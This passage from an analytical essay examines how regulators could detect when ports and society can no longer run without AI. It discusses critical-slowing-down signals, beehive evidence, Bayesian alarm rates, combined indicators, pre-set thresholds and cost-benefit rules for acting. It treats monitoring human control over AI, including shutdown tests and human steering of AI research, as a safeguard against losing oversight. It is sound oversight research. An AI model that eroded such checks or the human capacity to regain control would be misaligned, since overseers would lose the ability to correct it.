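Dependence on AI need not grow anywhere near this fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Services also need time to sign contracts and change how they work, and they lose experienced staff over years. The share of essential functions that critically depend on AI cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If it was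 40 per cent last year, the true figure today can be at most two and a half times as high.

Delay matters most for indicators that track AI itself, such as evidence of how fast AI companies are automating their research. Even people with full access to such evidence can take a long time to interpret it. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. In the eleven weeks METR spent on the assessment, a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would grow by about 60 per cent.

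### Would there be signs of an approaching tipping point?

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that don't require them to know exactly how a system works. Their main idea is critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it approaches some kinds of tipping point. In a simple model, the distance from normal, $x$, changes at each step according to

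$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If $a$ is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. If $a$ rises to 0.9, halving takes between six and seven steps, and because old disturbances pile up on new ones, the variance of $x$ roughly quadruples. Each reading also becomes more like the last. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive readings.

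At the port, the equivalent would be how long staff take to clear the backlog after the scheduler briefly fails. If staff needed two hours to clear the backlog from an hour's outage one year and six hours three years later, something would be wrong even if no tipping point existed.

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for such signals, and their model partly supports this. When people do nearly everything themselves, a small rise in delegation dies away at a rate proportional to $1-K$, where $K$ is AI's ability relative to that of human experts. Recovery should therefore take twice as long at $K = 0.85$ as at $K = 0.7$. But in their simulations, skill collapses before the point where recovery would stop altogether, because chance fluctuations push people into full dependence. And by their benchmark measure, AI passed 0.85 in 2023, so anyone who started monitoring now would have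 missed the approach.

Slowing down also precedes only certain kinds of change. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by a gradual change in conditions, by random shocks, and by conditions changing too fast. The gradual retirement of planners is an example of the first. A supplier's faulty update that disables every port overnight would be a shock, with no slowing beforehand. A port that could have adapted to AI over ten years but had to do it in one would be an example of the third. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings found in *Early warning signals* (2013) that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and that others slow down without shifting.

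Even when a system gives early warning signals, they may leave less time to act if it approaches its tipping point quickly. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes experiments on a device in which heat can set off violent sound waves. The signals gave no false warnings in the runs that stayed quiet, but they came with less warning the faster the experimenters changed the conditions. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) reports that a warning may be possible for one part of a linked system but not for another. By analogy, trouble at an AI developer might be visible while the ports that rely on its model look normal until they fail.

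The most instructive practical test comes from beekeeping. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) first simulated bee colonies approaching collapse. A year of data showed no lasting signal at any sampling rate. With 27 years of data, the signals became detectable after about 1,600 days, but only if readings were more frequent than every 100 days. A regulator who ran one fallback exercise a year would have only four readings after 1,600 days.

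They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy, five of which were infested with mites and later collapsed. Variance and correlation between readings distinguished the hives that collapsed from the healthy ones about as well as chance, or worse. A falling average temperature did slightly better. But in the detailed data, even the best threshold for the average eventually triggered an alert in all ten hives. With daily data, the alert went off in all five healthy hives and only three of the five that collapsed.

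Ten hives are a small sample, and findings about beehives may not apply to ports. Still, data on AI dependence are scarcer than data on hive temperature, and conditions are changing faster. Regulators would probably learn more from counting the people who can work without AI than from looking for subtle patterns in how that count fluctuates.

### Which measures leave enough time?

Nobody has seen the option to regain control close, so the timings below are judgements based on how each measure works.

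| Measure | When it is likely to move | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and ages of people who can work without AI | Years before the service would fail without AI | Probably, if the loss is gradual |
| Restoration time and retained capacity | As skilled people leave or lose practice | Probably, if operators test them every year |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | While results still look normal | Probably, because a test takes only weeks |
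| Shutdown times | As soon as someone changes the system | Only if operators repeat the test after each big change |
| Human steering of AI research | Possibly within months | Perhaps for the company, less likely for outsiders |
| Labour's share of the cost of making AI | Possibly only when machines take over the last essential tasks | Probably not |
| Formal voting power | Possibly long after people have begun to defer to AI | Probably not |
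| Economic growth | Before or after the point of no return | Unreliable |

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose that each year a port has a 2 per cent chance of losing the ability to run without AI. An indicator sounds an alarm in 90 per cent of the years when this is about to happen, and in 10 per cent of the years when it isn't. In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 real closures and 18 correct alarms, but also 98 false alarms in the 980 safe years. The chance that an alarm is right is

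$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 0.16.$$

Even an alarm that is wrong five times out of six raises the estimated chance of losing the option to regain control from 2 to 16 per cent. A year without an alarm lowers the estimate to about 0.2 per cent.

Real indicators could raise far more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that when researchers set tipping-point signals to catch 90 per cent of simulated transitions, around half of the stable cases also triggered an alarm. At that rate, fewer than 4 per cent of the port's alarms would be correct.

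A regulator could estimate these rates for individual ports by following hundreds of them for several years, but it would have to include the ones that never failed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that systems which collapse purely by chance can show the same patterns as systems heading for a tipping point, so anyone who studies only collapses may find warning signs that predict nothing. Humanity as a whole has no past closures to study. The same alarm would be right half the time if the yearly chance of closure were 10 per cent, but less than 2 per cent of the time if it were 0.2 per cent.

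More frequent readings shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. If each reading has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the port has an even chance of at least one false alarm in about seven years when it takes one reading a year. When it takes four, it reaches an even chance in less than two years. After a few false alarms, managers may start to ignore them. A port that measures more often therefore needs a stricter threshold for each reading.

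### Combining indicators

Adding a second, equally good indicator can make alarms much more reliable if both must trigger, or catch more closures if either is enough. The table assumes that their errors are independent.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Closures caught | False alarms in safe years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 10% |
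| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 62% |

If the indicators' mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both relied on the same AI system's reports, an alarm from both would be right only 24 per cent of the time.

Waiting for both indicators also leaves less time to act. If the number of planners gives three years' warning and a failed fallback exercise gives one, a port that waits for both has one year, which is less than it takes to train a planner.

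The choice of rule should also reflect that regaining control requires all four conditions, so a failure in any one is reason for alarm. Before doing anything expensive, though, it makes sense to look for a second kind of evidence that the condition has failed.

### Fixing thresholds in advance

If a port waits to see how many planners it has before deciding how many are too few, the people who would have to pay for training can always argue for a lower threshold. There is also a statistical reason to set the threshold early, since *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* warns that researchers can choose data, filters and thresholds that fit past tipping points perfectly but fail on future ones.

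The lead-time test can supply the threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = \text{minimum needed} + \text{yearly loss} \times \text{years needed to respond}.$$

If the port needs at least 12 planners, loses three a year and takes 36 months to respond, it should act when the number falls to 21. Counting planners quarterly would shorten the response to 27 months and lower the threshold to 19. With that shorter response, the threshold would rise to 24 if planners started leaving at five a year.

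Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows how a rule written in advance can still leave room for argument. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the pace must double and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra thought it already had. The written rule probably helped keep the disagreement short, but Anthropic was still the one deciding whether it had met the threshold.

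A useful threshold needs a named outsider to measure the indicator and a response that follows automatically when the threshold is crossed. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels would need both, as well as clearer rules for assigning a level. Regulators should be free to correct a bad threshold, but the correction should apply only to future measurements.

### Acting on weak evidence

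Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average when the chance of closure is above $c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of acting and $L$ is the loss it would prevent. For a port that would lose $100 million if it could no longer run without AI, that threshold is $c$ divided by $100 million.

| Action | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Run an extra fallback exercise | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Train more planners | $1 million | 1% |
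| Stop giving new work to the AI scheduler | $10 million | 10% |
| Withdraw the AI scheduler | $60 million | 60% |

One alarm, which raises the chance of loss to 16 per cent, justifies the first three actions. Withdrawing the scheduler would require two independent alarms. A port with no indicators should still train planners, because its starting 2 per cent chance is high enough to justify that. These figures assume that each action would certainly work. If stopping new work prevented the loss only half the time, it would be justified only at a 20 per cent chance, so one alarm would no longer be enough.

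Despite poor results, Proverbio and colleagues reach a similar view about bees. An unreliable alert could still help a beekeeper if it came a month early and led to preventive action, since treating a healthy hive for mites costs much less than losing a hive.

The rule works less well for humanity as a whole, because the loss could be so large that almost any chance of it would seem to justify almost any measure, including switching off systems that hospitals need. Governments could start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as a three-month pause on handing new essential functions to AI while inspectors run a second test.
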